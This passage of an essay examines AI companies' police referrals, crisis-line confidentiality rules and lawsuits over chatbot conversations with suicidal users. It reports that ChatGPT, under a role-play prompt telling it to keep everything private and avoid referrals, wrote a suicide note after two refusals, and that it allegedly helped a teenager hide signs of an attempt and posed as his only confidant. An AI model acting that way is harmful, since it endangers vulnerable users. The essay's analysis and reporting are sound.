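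Under this procedure, OpenAI's staff decide whether to refer a user to the police. ChatGPT can refuse to help, suggest local crisis services and urge the user to seek emergency help, but it does not contact the police. A model with access to email or a telephone could technically send a report on its own. That would skip the stages at which people discard mistaken flags, and most flags for something as rare as a planned killing are likely to be mistaken.

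### Two hundred referrals and two arrests

On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It did not give the number of arrests, the countries involved or a figure for any earlier quarter. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing these details.

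The total is small for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI now seems to send conversations to the police on its own initiative more often than governments ask for them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests, though the referral total covers a different period. When police request chats for an investigation, they usually already have a suspect, whereas in a referral the company is the first to suspect the user.

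OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with two news reports, one of them about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT, over two months, to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August on condition that he wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. He must therefore have been arrested in June, so he is probably not one of the 200 or so people in the third-quarter figure.

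The farmer's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators lacked evidence they needed, because a sentence about killing a child could be a plan, a confession of a horrifying thought, or an answer to a question from the chatbot. A therapist who reports a threat can describe the conversation that led to it, but a company that sends only the user's messages may hide its own product's part in the exchange.

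In the other case, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude in September 2026 that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. This account comes from *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026). The headline of one news report it cites gives her explanation that she used Claude as a diary.

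Anthropic had good reason to take the messages seriously, because they named a weapon and a target. It is less clear whether she committed a crime by writing them. Cheon and colleagues point out that some laws against threats assume the threat reached another person, or could have. If she believed only a program would read her words, she may not have intended to frighten anyone. The sheriff's office learned of the threat because Anthropic passed it on.

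A therapist's report about a patient can lead to hospitalization or prosecution. A police referral from an AI company is more likely to lead to an arrest, because the police usually receive the threat in the user's own written words. The referral might still be justified, since the officers could have been in danger. But the need to prevent an attack doesn't by itself justify punishing someone for a message.

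### Eight criteria and 27 company documents

Cheon and colleagues tried to work out when a police referral is justified and how much companies tell users about their referral practices. They started from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. According to the theory, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and passing it on violates their privacy if it breaks those norms. For example, a patient expects her doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to her employer.

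There are few settled norms for conversations with AI, so the researchers started from the protective position that a company should use a conversation only to reply to the user unless it can justify doing something else. They then examined three sets of rules that already permit disclosure to prevent harm: HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. Conditions that all three share mostly became "required". Conditions found in only some of them could be "presumptive", meaning a company may depart from them only under a narrow exception it has published in advance. The researchers also added conditions of their own, such as human review.

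They checked 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI against the resulting criteria:

| Criterion | Status | What the companies' documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to such harm |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to imminent risks |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
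| A human decides from facts in the chat, and the company publishes which facts count | Required | Only OpenAI states that humans decide; no company publishes the facts |
| The recipient suits the risk, so that self-harm does not go to the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI limits police referrals to risks to others |
| The company passes on only what is necessary | Required | Only Microsoft mentions a limit |
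| The state separately controls use of the chat to punish the user | Recommended | Not assessed, because it is a matter for the state |
| The company explains the procedure in advance and tells the user after a referral | First part required, second recommended | Only OpenAI explains the whole procedure; no company promises to tell the user |

OpenAI does best in this comparison, but its good results depend on which of its documents is applied. Its safety notice limits referrals to imminent risks to others. Its privacy policy also lets it share information with governments for purposes that include protecting rights and property. OpenAI does not state which document takes priority. The researchers followed the safety notice because it is more specific. If they had followed the privacy policy, no company would have counted as limiting its referrals. OpenAI could resolve this by adding a sentence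 to its privacy policy.

Anthropic's documents allow it to report serious harm to any person or to property, at its "sole discretion". That wording would cover the Florida referral, but also a user who confesses to planning a large theft.

The researchers based their ratings on the wording of the companies' public documents, some of which is vague. Three of them rated each company on each point, and all three agreed on 41 of the 48 ratings. What a company does may also differ from its public documents. For example, Anthropic's documents do not mention human review before a referral, but in the Florida case its staff reviewed the messages first.

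The presumption that a referral requires an imminent threat and an identifiable target would probably have ruled out referring a user who only described scenarios of gun violence. The researchers allow an exception when the conversation shows concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon or scouting a location, and a human has confirmed that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. Whether Van Rootselaar's June 2025 chats met that test depends on what the reviewers saw. Her reported conversations about the ammunition device would be relevant if they took place before the ban.

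If a company publishes that a weapon, a target and a date lead to a police referral, a user can leave those details out. The researchers discuss this drawback only briefly, replying that companies need to publish only the facts that lead to a referral and can keep their detection methods secret. That seems right for most people, since someone in distress who writes about violent thoughts is not studying the rules to get around them, and a careful planner has reason to stay silent whatever the company publishes.

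A promise to tell users afterwards would also make mistaken referrals easier to discover. A user can appeal a ban from OpenAI, but he may never learn that the company reported him to the police, so he can't complain that reviewers mistook his short story for a plan.

### A base-rate example with 800 million users

Predicting violence is hard for therapists because very few of their patients kill anyone. It is harder still for an AI company because most of its users have no connection to violence. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). The other figures in this example are invented.

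Suppose 800 of those users are planning to kill someone and reveal something about it in their chats. The automated system flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then refer 90% of the flagged planners and 1% of the flagged harmless users.

| | Real planners | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 800 | about 800 million |
| Flagged by the automated system | 720 | about 800,000 |
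| Referred to the police after review | 648 | about 8,000 |

The automated system correctly leaves 99.9% of harmless users unflagged, yet fewer than one in a thousand of its flags concerns a real planner. The flags would be useless to the police if a company sent them on without review. After human review, about one referral in 13 concerns a real planner. That large improvement is the best argument for requiring a human decision, but the police would still investigate about 12 harmless people for every real planner. They would also hear nothing about 152 planners, because the software missed 80 and the reviewers dismissed 72.

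A company could afford to have people read the flags. At ten minutes each, 800,000 flags would take about 133,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 75 people. Judging them accurately would be harder. For nearly half of the referrals to be correct, reviewers would have to dismiss 999 of every 1,000 harmless users while still recognising 90% of the planners. Few tests of human judgement have found accuracy close to that, and a planner who presents his questions as fiction will look very much like the novelists reviewers should dismiss.

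Whether 12 mistaken referrals for each correct one are too many depends on what the police do next. If two officers visit, talk for ten minutes and leave, many people would accept that ratio to prevent a killing. They would accept it less readily if the mistaken referrals led to armed raids or to 54 days in custody. Justice Tobriner thought that saving lives justified unnecessary warnings, but he was thinking mostly of warnings to potential victims, which burden the person who confided less than a police referral does.

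OpenAI's actual figure of just over 200 referrals in a quarter is far below the 8,648 in the example. OpenAI may have fewer users planning violence than the example assumes, or it may filter much more strictly and miss more of them. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from the published numbers. If OpenAI reported how many referrals the police found justified, and how many users committed violence after reviewers dismissed their cases, outsiders could begin to estimate both kinds of error.

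### A narrow duty to protect

American law requires online companies that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page. But the law lets companies decide whether to report threats of violence. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except people who profit from the product.

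The reporting rule for abuse images would be a poor model for threats. An image is often evidence of a crime by itself, while a violent sentence may be a joke, a song lyric or a nightmare. Police already struggle with the volume of image reports, many of them of poor quality, according to a 2024 study that Cheon and colleagues cite. If a company had to report every apparent threat, the police might receive something like the 800,000 flags in the example.

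*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) argues for a much narrower duty. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, would let courts adapt the therapist's duty to AI companies case by case, starting with conversations that automated systems have flagged as dangerous. She considers Tumbler Ridge relatively straightforward because the software had flagged the account and people had reviewed it, so OpenAI only had to decide what to do about the danger.

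She also argues that such a duty would be easier to justify for a company than for a therapist. A therapist who warns someone must break a professional duty of confidentiality, while AI companies owe their users a weaker duty or none. She is right about the law but overlooks users who believe that health-privacy law protects their chats. Those users may become less candid after reading about police referrals, even though they never had that protection.

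There is little direct evidence on whether chatbot users would hold back. Cheon and colleagues rely on studies of government surveillance, including one that found fewer visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics such as terrorism after Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013. People who confide in a chatbot may be less cautious than people looking up terrorism, or they may be more cautious because they have more to lose.

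The main objection to Lior's proposal, which she raises herself, is that companies lack a clinician's knowledge of the person. Even trained psychotherapists struggle to predict violence, and she asks how developers or content moderators could be expected to do it. A therapist may know that a patient has talked about killing his boss every December for six years and has never been violent, while a reviewer who reads only this December's chat might see an imminent threat.

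The company has the user's exact words, perhaps from hundreds of conversations, while therapists work from memory and notes. It can see that a user has moved from asking about past shootings to asking about his own school. But these records contain only what the user chose to type, so they won't show that he is smiling, that his brother has taken his guns away, or that he says this sort of thing to everyone. The company could have the assistant ask about such things, as a therapist would. But a user who answered honestly because he thought he was getting help would then be supplying evidence for a referral, so the company would have to tell him beforehand how it might use his answers.

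A lack of context can also be a reason to contact the police, because they may be able to find out things the company can't, such as whether a user has access to guns and whether anyone has complained about him before. So a company needs only enough evidence to justify an inquiry before it refers a user, even if it isn't confident that he will attack. The objection still matters, because the inquiry may frighten or endanger someone harmless. Police officers aren't clinicians either, and those who questioned Poddar found him rational.

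A legal duty could also push companies to refer too many people. They would risk a lawsuit over every attack they failed to report, while a harmless user would find it hard to sue over a mistaken referral that nobody told him about. Lior also worries that companies might stop monitoring to avoid learning anything that would trigger the duty, though she expects courts to reject such wilful blindness.

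Lior's second example is *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that Gemini encouraged his son to kill himself. According to his complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, and the company never restricted it. Lior thinks these facts might support a duty to protect users from themselves, for instance by restricting the account or alerting the authorities. A duty that covered suicide would apply to far more people than one limited to threats of murder, and sending the police would be the wrong response for many of them.

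A workable rule for AI companies might follow Justice Mosk's view in *Tarasoff* that therapists should be liable only for violence they had actually foreseen. An AI company would then be liable if its own trained reviewers had concluded that a user was a serious danger and the company took no reasonable steps to protect the people at risk. It would not be liable for failing to spot a killer among hundreds of millions of users, so it would have less reason to report everyone who seemed worrying. Under this rule, the Tumbler Ridge cases would depend on whether OpenAI's reviewers had judged the threat credible, which their messages and testimony could establish.

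The rule would give companies a reason to discourage reviewers from writing down frank conclusions. A court could counter this by requiring the company to record a reason for every case it closes after an in-depth investigation. There should be few enough of these cases for someone senior to read every recorded reason.

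## Samaritans and 988: two rules for suicidal callers

A therapist who warns a threatened wife breaks a patient's confidence to protect someone else, but when a person threatens suicide, the one in danger is the one who confided, and he may not want protection. Crisis lines disagree about whether the listener may then act against his wishes. Samaritans, in Britain and Ireland, leaves the decision to an adult caller who is able to make it. In the United States, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline requires its counsellors, as a last resort, to send emergency services to a caller who has refused them, a practice widely known as active rescue.

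### Chad Varah's helpline and the caller's right to decide

Chad Varah, a London vicar, answered the first call to his helpline for suicidal people on 2 November 1953. On entering the ministry, he had conducted the funeral of a 14-year-old girl who killed herself because she believed she had a sexually transmitted disease. According to St Stephen Walbrook, the church whose crypt housed the helpline, she had started her periods and had no one to turn to. Varah described the helpline as "a man willing to listen, with a base and an emergency telephone", a description Samaritans still quotes.

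Varah soon stopped answering the telephone himself and handed it over to his volunteers in February 1954, according to his account in *Why Rev. Chad Varah started The Samaritans*. He would still select, supervise and if necessary dismiss them, and would see the clients who needed more than their "befriending". The organisation answered more than 134 million calls for help in its first 70 years, according to Samaritans' *70 years of listening*.

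Samaritans volunteers listen without judging callers or telling them what to do. If a man has lost his job and can't face telling his wife, a volunteer might ask what he fears would happen if he told her, but would not advise him to tell her. Volunteers raise the subject of suicide themselves. The Nightline Association, which supports student listening services, cites Samaritans as an example of a helpline that asks about suicide in every call.

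Some Samaritans branches used to promise complete secrecy, close to the seal of confession. e-Volunteerism quotes a statement from branches in Western Australia and New Hampshire that there were "no exceptions", whatever the caller's age or state of mind. Samaritans now publishes exceptions. It may tell others about a child at risk or an adult who can't make decisions, for instance because he doesn't understand the risks or loses consciousness during the call. It may also contact other services, after discussing it with the caller, if someone identifies a child or vulnerable adult suffering abuse.

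Samaritans can use these exceptions only if it knows who or where the caller is, and callers choose whether to share that. A caller who wants to be sure that nobody comes can withhold their address.

The hardest part of this rule is judging whether a caller is capable of deciding. Depression may convince a man that his children would be better off without him, even though he understands exactly what an overdose would do. A volunteer who considers only whether he understands the risks has to respect his decision, while one who treats the wish to die as proof that he can't decide would have to deny every suicidal caller that right.

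### The 988 procedure for imminent risk

People who contact 988 reach one of more than 200 local centres, which a nonprofit called Vibrant Emotional Health coordinates. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires every centre to follow the same sequence:

1. The counsellor asks everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day.
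2. If the person has had such thoughts, the counsellor explores how much they want to die, whether they intend to act, whether they are capable of it, and what might hold them back.
3. If the risk is imminent, the counsellor seeks the person's cooperation and looks for the least invasive step that would keep them safe.
4. If the person still can't or won't secure their own safety, or an attempt is already under way and cooperation has failed, the counsellor must send emergency services with or without consent.

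988 Lifeline's supplementary guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking the opening questions within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text conversation. It defines risk as imminent when the counsellor believes that, without action, the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future. A less invasive step might be having a relative take away the person's pills or sending a mobile crisis team with mental health training.

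Counsellors can consult a supervisor at any hour. A supervisor reviews every dispatch of emergency services, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether a gentler approach could have worked. The centre must check that the responders reached the person.

A December 2022 revision dropped the term "active rescue" from the policy. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis-line director, told Mad in America that the new policy was "not that different" in practice.

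The two services would treat the same man as follows:

| Situation | Samaritans | 988 |
|---|---|---|
| He plans to take an overdose tonight and refuses all help | Keeps the call confidential if he is able to decide | Must send emergency services if persuasion and milder steps fail |
| He has taken the overdose, is lucid and refuses an ambulance | Keeps the call confidential while he is able to decide | Must send emergency services if he won't cooperate |
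| He loses consciousness during the call | May send an ambulance if it knows where he is | Must send emergency services |

A Samaritans volunteer has to judge whether he can decide, while a 988 counsellor has to judge how close he is to death.

### Monitored calls and counsellors' reports

The American policy began as a response to evidence that crisis workers were doing too little. In 2003 and 2004, Brian Mishara and colleagues listened silently to calls on an earlier national network, 1-800-SUICIDE. *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007) covers 2,611 calls to 14 centres and reports that helpers did not systematically assess suicide risk. In 33 calls, a suicide attempt was in progress. Helpers were known to have sent emergency services in six of these, and in eight others the caller had a change of mind. In the remaining 19, the researchers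 observed nothing that reduced the danger.

*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) examines how counsellors applied the policy on imminent risk that the Lifeline had adopted. At eight centres, 132 counsellors filled in a form after each call in which they thought the risk was imminent, 491 calls in all. On 39% of these calls, the danger fell enough that nobody needed to send emergency services. Counsellors sent them with the caller's agreement on 19% of calls and without it on 25%. When an attempt was in progress, they sent help on 76 of 99 calls, a far larger share than Mishara's team had observed. The comparison is rough because Gould's figures come from the counsellors' own reports.

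Counsellors intervened without agreement for 18% of callers who engaged well with them and 54% of those who engaged poorly. Good listening may make such interventions unnecessary, but callers who have already swallowed pills may also be the least able to talk. Volunteers intervened without agreement on 43% of their calls and paid staff on 24%. The volunteers may have had less practice at persuading people, since counsellors who spent more hours a week on the phones also intervened this way less often.

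Evidence on how callers fare afterwards is encouraging but incomplete. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers, on average 13 days after their call. Nearly 98% thought the call had helped, and 88% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. About 41% had thought about suicide again since. Callers who felt that the counsellor had listened and worked with them reported better results, while receiving a referral for treatment made no measurable difference. But counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services to take part, so the study leaves out the people the dispute is about, those to whom 988 had sent the police or an ambulance.

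After 988 began in July 2022, suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 were 11% below projections, and 18% below in the states that used it most, according to PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026). PolicyLab cautions that this does not establish cause. Even if 988 caused the difference, we could not tell from these figures how much was due to active rescue and how much to having someone to talk to. Gould and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which Samaritans callers reported feeling less alone and more hopeful afterward. None of these studies compares deaths under the two rules.

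### How often 988 sends help, and who fears it

The 988 Lifeline tells the public that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, and that over half of these dispatches have the caller's consent. Drapeau (2024), a researcher at Vibrant, published the underlying figures in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* One group of centres answered 1,968,317 calls between late 2019 and 2023 and sent emergency services 38,759 times. The caller consented in 16,779 of these cases and did not in 16,402. In the other 5,578, responders could not find the person and the records do not show whether there had been consent. The claim about consent holds for these centres only if those 5,578 cases are excluded.

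By this count, 988 overrides the wishes of about one caller in 120. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) puts the number of calls since the launch at 15.8 million, so if that proportion has held, 988 has overridden callers' wishes roughly 130,000 times. Among callers at imminent risk, about a quarter received emergency services they had not agreed to, and this is the more relevant figure for a person deciding whether to ring because he is about to kill himself. Both proportions are approximate because centres record these cases differently. Practice may differ too. In a sample from 2007, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%.

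Many Americans expect worse. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that contacting 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. Some of those people might still call. Wise (2026) reports in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* that fewer than one in five people in crisis use the line, but people may stay away for other reasons, such as never having heard of it or preferring to talk to a friend. Studies of callers can't show whether fear keeps people away, because they leave out anyone who was too frightened to call. Researchers could learn more by describing different rescue policies to people who have been suicidal and asking which service they would contact and how much they would tell it.

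### The case against rescue without consent

Trans Lifeline, an American hotline for transgender people, rejects active rescue without consent. Its paper *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to interventions without consent and for more money for consent-based crisis care. For someone who has had a bad encounter with the police, an officer at the door can turn a private crisis into a dangerous one, and someone held in hospital against her will may never ring a crisis line again. 988 accepts part of this argument, acknowledging that contact with emergency services can be "traumatic and dangerous" for some people.

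The main reply is that a wish to die is often mixed with a wish to live, and may pass. In a 2025 study by Gould and colleagues, 17% of the callers interviewed said they had definitely wanted to die at the time of the call, 12% said they had definitely wanted to live, and the rest were somewhere in between. A man who takes an overdose and then rings a crisis line has done something that might save him. If an ambulance comes, he may be furious, but he can still decide later what he thinks about it.

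This argument is strong when an attempt is under way but weaker when the counsellor is predicting one, because the risk of suicide can change within hours. Drapeau quotes a psychiatrist's complaint that the word "imminence" casts "a spell of certitude where none exists". In Gould's 2016 study, counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's agreement on 121 calls and reported an attempt in progress on only 47 of them. Most of the others depended on a judgement about what the caller would do next. If 988 limited active rescue to attempts in progress, it would keep the best-justified part of its policy and override far fewer people, but some callers would die whose counsellors had correctly predicted an attempt.

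Whichever rule a service adopts, it can explain the rule before callers decide what to disclose. According to the Nightline Association, some helplines explain as soon as a caller mentions suicide that they may break confidentiality if he is at immediate risk and gives his location. A caller who then gives his address has some idea of what might follow. Giving it also lets a caller accept help that he wants but can't ask for.

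An AI assistant can ask 988's two opening questions as well as a volunteer can, and it would learn more by asking them than by going straight to a hotline number. Samaritans' rule would be harder for it to apply. A volunteer on the telephone can hear slurred speech, and if the caller stops answering while the line is still open, she has reason to think he has passed out. When a chatbot user stops typing, he may have lost consciousness or gone to bed. An assistant in a plain chat cannot send an ambulance in either case, so when it alerts no one to an adult's suicidal plans, that doesn't show that anyone has judged him able to decide. The trusted contact that OpenAI has announced for adults is closer to 988's milder steps, since the user chooses beforehand whom the company may alert.

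### A different stranger each night

Samaritans tells callers that a stranger can be easier to talk to, because they don't have to worry about the stranger's feelings or opinion of them. A woman who has thought about leaving her children can say so to a volunteer she will never meet. If she calls again the next night, she will probably reach someone else, who doesn't know what she said and won't be disappointed that she feels no better. She can describe herself differently or talk about something else.

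This arrangement suits a single bad night. *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* describes Samaritans' model as one-off support, although many people call repeatedly over a long period and some services limit how often they can. A regular caller may have to repeat the worst part of her story to each new volunteer. More seriously, the volunteers may all miss that she has stopped mentioning her sister, or that a vague wish to die has become a plan. Ashby's critics faulted him for missing a pattern in what DeMeerleer had told him over several years, but a volunteer who has known a caller for ten minutes doesn't have that history to draw on.

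Gould's 2016 study of calls that counsellors considered emergencies gives some idea of how much a listener who doesn't know the caller can miss. Counsellors could often report whether the caller had a plan, but on more than 30% of the calls they did not know whether the caller had attempted suicide before. They also often didn't know about past violence or substance abuse. They believed that 15% of the calls came from people who had made an earlier call of this kind to the same centre, but the researchers could not identify repeat callers because the centres collected so little identifying information.

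Services can offer some continuity to callers who want it. Samaritans records information for agreed follow-up calls and support plans, and may share it internally so that the next volunteer is up to date. In an earlier American study cited by Gould and colleagues, 80% of the callers interviewed after receiving follow-up calls said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. The study relied on callers' own judgements, but it suggests that many people welcome a listener who knows what happened last time.

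An assistant with memory off is like the new volunteer, in that the user gets a fresh start but has to explain everything again. He may feel as anonymous as someone calling a crisis line, but the company has his account and a transcript. With memory on, he is no longer talking to a stranger, but the assistant can notice that he mentioned the same pills last week.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

People who are anonymous to the listener still have little protection if the organisation keeps the conversation and finds another use for it. Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers answer people in crisis by text message. In January 2022 Politico reported that it had shared data from these conversations with Loris, a commercial company it had created. Loris sold software to help customer-service staff handle difficult exchanges. Crisis Text Line, which had a financial interest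 in Loris, responded that it had removed identifying details and that its terms of service disclosed the arrangement. Within days, after heavy criticism, it stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete what it had already sent.

The arrangement had a reasonable purpose. Income from Loris could have helped pay for a free service, and better-trained customer-service staff harm nobody. If the details could not identify anyone, it may even have satisfied canon 984, which forbids a confessor to use what he hears to the penitent's detriment. But it would have broken the Catechism's broader rule against making any use of a confession. Many critics made a similar objection, that people had written those messages to get help in a crisis and a company was using them to improve complaint handling.

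The terms of service were a poor answer to this objection. Someone who is deciding whether to stay alive is unlikely to read a data policy closely, and if she does, she may feel that she has to accept it to get a reply. Gould's team needed callers' permission for the interviews it published in 2025, and had counsellors ask for it at the end of the call, once the crisis intervention was over. Of the 1,169 callers they asked, 900 agreed to let the researchers contact them. An AI company that wants to train a model on a conversation about suicide could also ask on another day, and leave the conversation out if the user doesn't answer.

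## Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT and referral to help

Priests, therapists and crisis volunteers refer people they can't help enough on their own to someone better placed to help. AI assistants do this too, usually by giving the number of a crisis line. ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, the 988 crisis line number and urged her to see a professional. She already had a therapist, who never learned that she was thinking about suicide.

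### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

Rottenberg left her job as a public health policy analyst in Washington in 2024 and spent the summer travelling. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts what followed. That autumn she became anxious and slept badly, and by Thanksgiving she was calling it depression. She moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, helped her find a local therapist. In early February 2025 she killed herself. Her parents, her therapist and her best friend had not known how bad things were.

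Months later the friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Much of it was about recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But Rottenberg had also entered a prompt, popular on Reddit, that made ChatGPT play a therapist called Harry. The television station WKBW reported that the prompt included instructions not to refer her to professionals or outside services, and to keep everything private.

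ChatGPT did not always follow Rottenberg's instructions. When she wrote that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery, it praised her courage and gave much the same advice a crisis counsellor might have given. Its six-step plan listed 988 and included talking to a therapist, considering medication, and writing down what set the thoughts off, what helped, and whom to call in an emergency. Up@dawn 2.0's *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025) quotes a New York Times essay in which her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote that ChatGPT also advised limiting access to anything she might use to harm herself.

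Reiley thinks her daughter found the plan easy to ignore because it was a long list of bullet points. NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit and struggled with suicidal thoughts as a young adult. Whiteside concluded that ChatGPT had answered Rottenberg's requests without necessarily responding to her state of mind. She would have started with the suicidal thoughts, asking what they had been like that day and what had happened just before the first one. She would also have asked why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Whiteside saw a great deal of shame in the log, and ChatGPT never asked about it.

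Reiley adds that any competent therapist would have assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide, and that ChatGPT did not. The omission is hard to excuse, because asking about intent and plans requires only conversation.

Rottenberg also asked ChatGPT to write her suicide note. It refused twice, and the third time it wrote the note she left for her parents. A person who had refused the same request twice would probably have been more alarmed by the third. If Rottenberg made the requests in separate chats, the model may not have had access to the earlier refusals, because in early 2025 ChatGPT's memory carried only a list of saved items between chats, although OpenAI's stored records would have included all three requests.

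Reiley does not believe that ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, according to *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026). But she says that without the chatbot, more of Sophie's distress would have spilled over into her relationships with real people, "and she might be alive today". This is plausible but impossible to check. People hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed, and someone as ashamed as Sophie might have told nobody. Sophie did, however, put these thoughts into words for ChatGPT, which could have helped her repeat them to her therapist.

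### Raine v. OpenAI and more than 100 referrals

The parents of Adam Raine do blame ChatGPT for their son's death. Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, first used it for homework. He killed himself in April 2025. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated and assisted his plans, according to the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which announced the suit.

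By the parents' account, ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources as the conversation about suicide continued, but often did not. Fortune (2025) reports that after an attempt in March, Raine asked how to hide the visible marks, and ChatGPT told him. He mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as concerning self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the parents' allegation that ChatGPT "positioned itself as the only confidant who understood Adam". If they are right, the rest of the conversation undermined the referrals, just as a school counsellor would by giving a boy a hotline number and then helping him hide a suicide attempt from his family.

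OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of the chats shows it did not cause his death. It said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). According to the summary of the filing in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), he had also written that he kept reaching out to people, including ones he trusted. OpenAI also argued that Raine had misused the product, since its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

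The two sides' descriptions of the chats can both be true, because ChatGPT may have referred Raine to help 100 times and failed to do so on many other occasions. The figure helps OpenAI less than it might seem to, because a therapist who had given a boy the same advice 100 times while he was still planning his death should have realised long before that it wasn't working. The misuse argument is weaker still, because any company offering a general-purpose chatbot should expect suicidal teenagers to write about suicide. OpenAI's best argument is about causation. Raine had been at risk for years, and a jury would have to decide how much difference ChatGPT made.

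After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that some safeguards may not work in longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). People confide most in long conversations, so a user who had talked to ChatGPT for months could get a worse response than a new user who asked a single alarming question.

The Superior Court of California has since combined the Raines' suit with others in a coordinated proceeding called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (*Order Re*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers said in July 2026 that there could soon be 50 or more suits, and the litigation may take years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

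By 1 December the proceeding contained 33 suits, and a central dispute was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which does not require proof that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case the families will probably have to prove negligence.

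The public may eventually see more of what Raine and ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal and accused the parents of quoting them selectively. The family then chose to keep only part of them sealed, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025).

### What a good referral involves

Suppose a student tells a university chaplain that she has been thinking about killing herself. The chaplain first finds out whether she is in danger that day. He then explains why he thinks the counselling service could help her in particular, perhaps because she hasn't slept for a week and a doctor there could treat that. If she hesitates, he asks what is putting her off.

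Once she agrees, he calls the service while she is in the room, introduces her, and passes on what she has said he may share. Professionals call this a warm handoff. It means she doesn't have to explain everything again to a stranger or find the courage to call by herself later. He stays with her until someone from the service has spoken to her. A few days later he asks how it went, and if the appointment fell through, he helps her get another.

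A telephone number alone achieves very little of this. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to kill themselves "need to be connected to a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment". Similarly, Gould and colleagues found that getting a referral made no measurable difference to crisis-line callers.

An assistant could do more of the chaplain's work than ChatGPT did for Rottenberg:

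| Part of the referral | A model in a plain chat | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about suicidal thoughts and immediate danger | Can do it | Nothing |
| Explain why a service suits this person | Can do it from what the user has written in the chat | Memory, if the relevant facts are in earlier chats |
| Ask what is putting the person off | Can do it | Nothing |
| Help the person find words for a therapist or parent | Can do it | Nothing |
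| Name a service that the person can reach | Can do it if it knows the country | The user's location |
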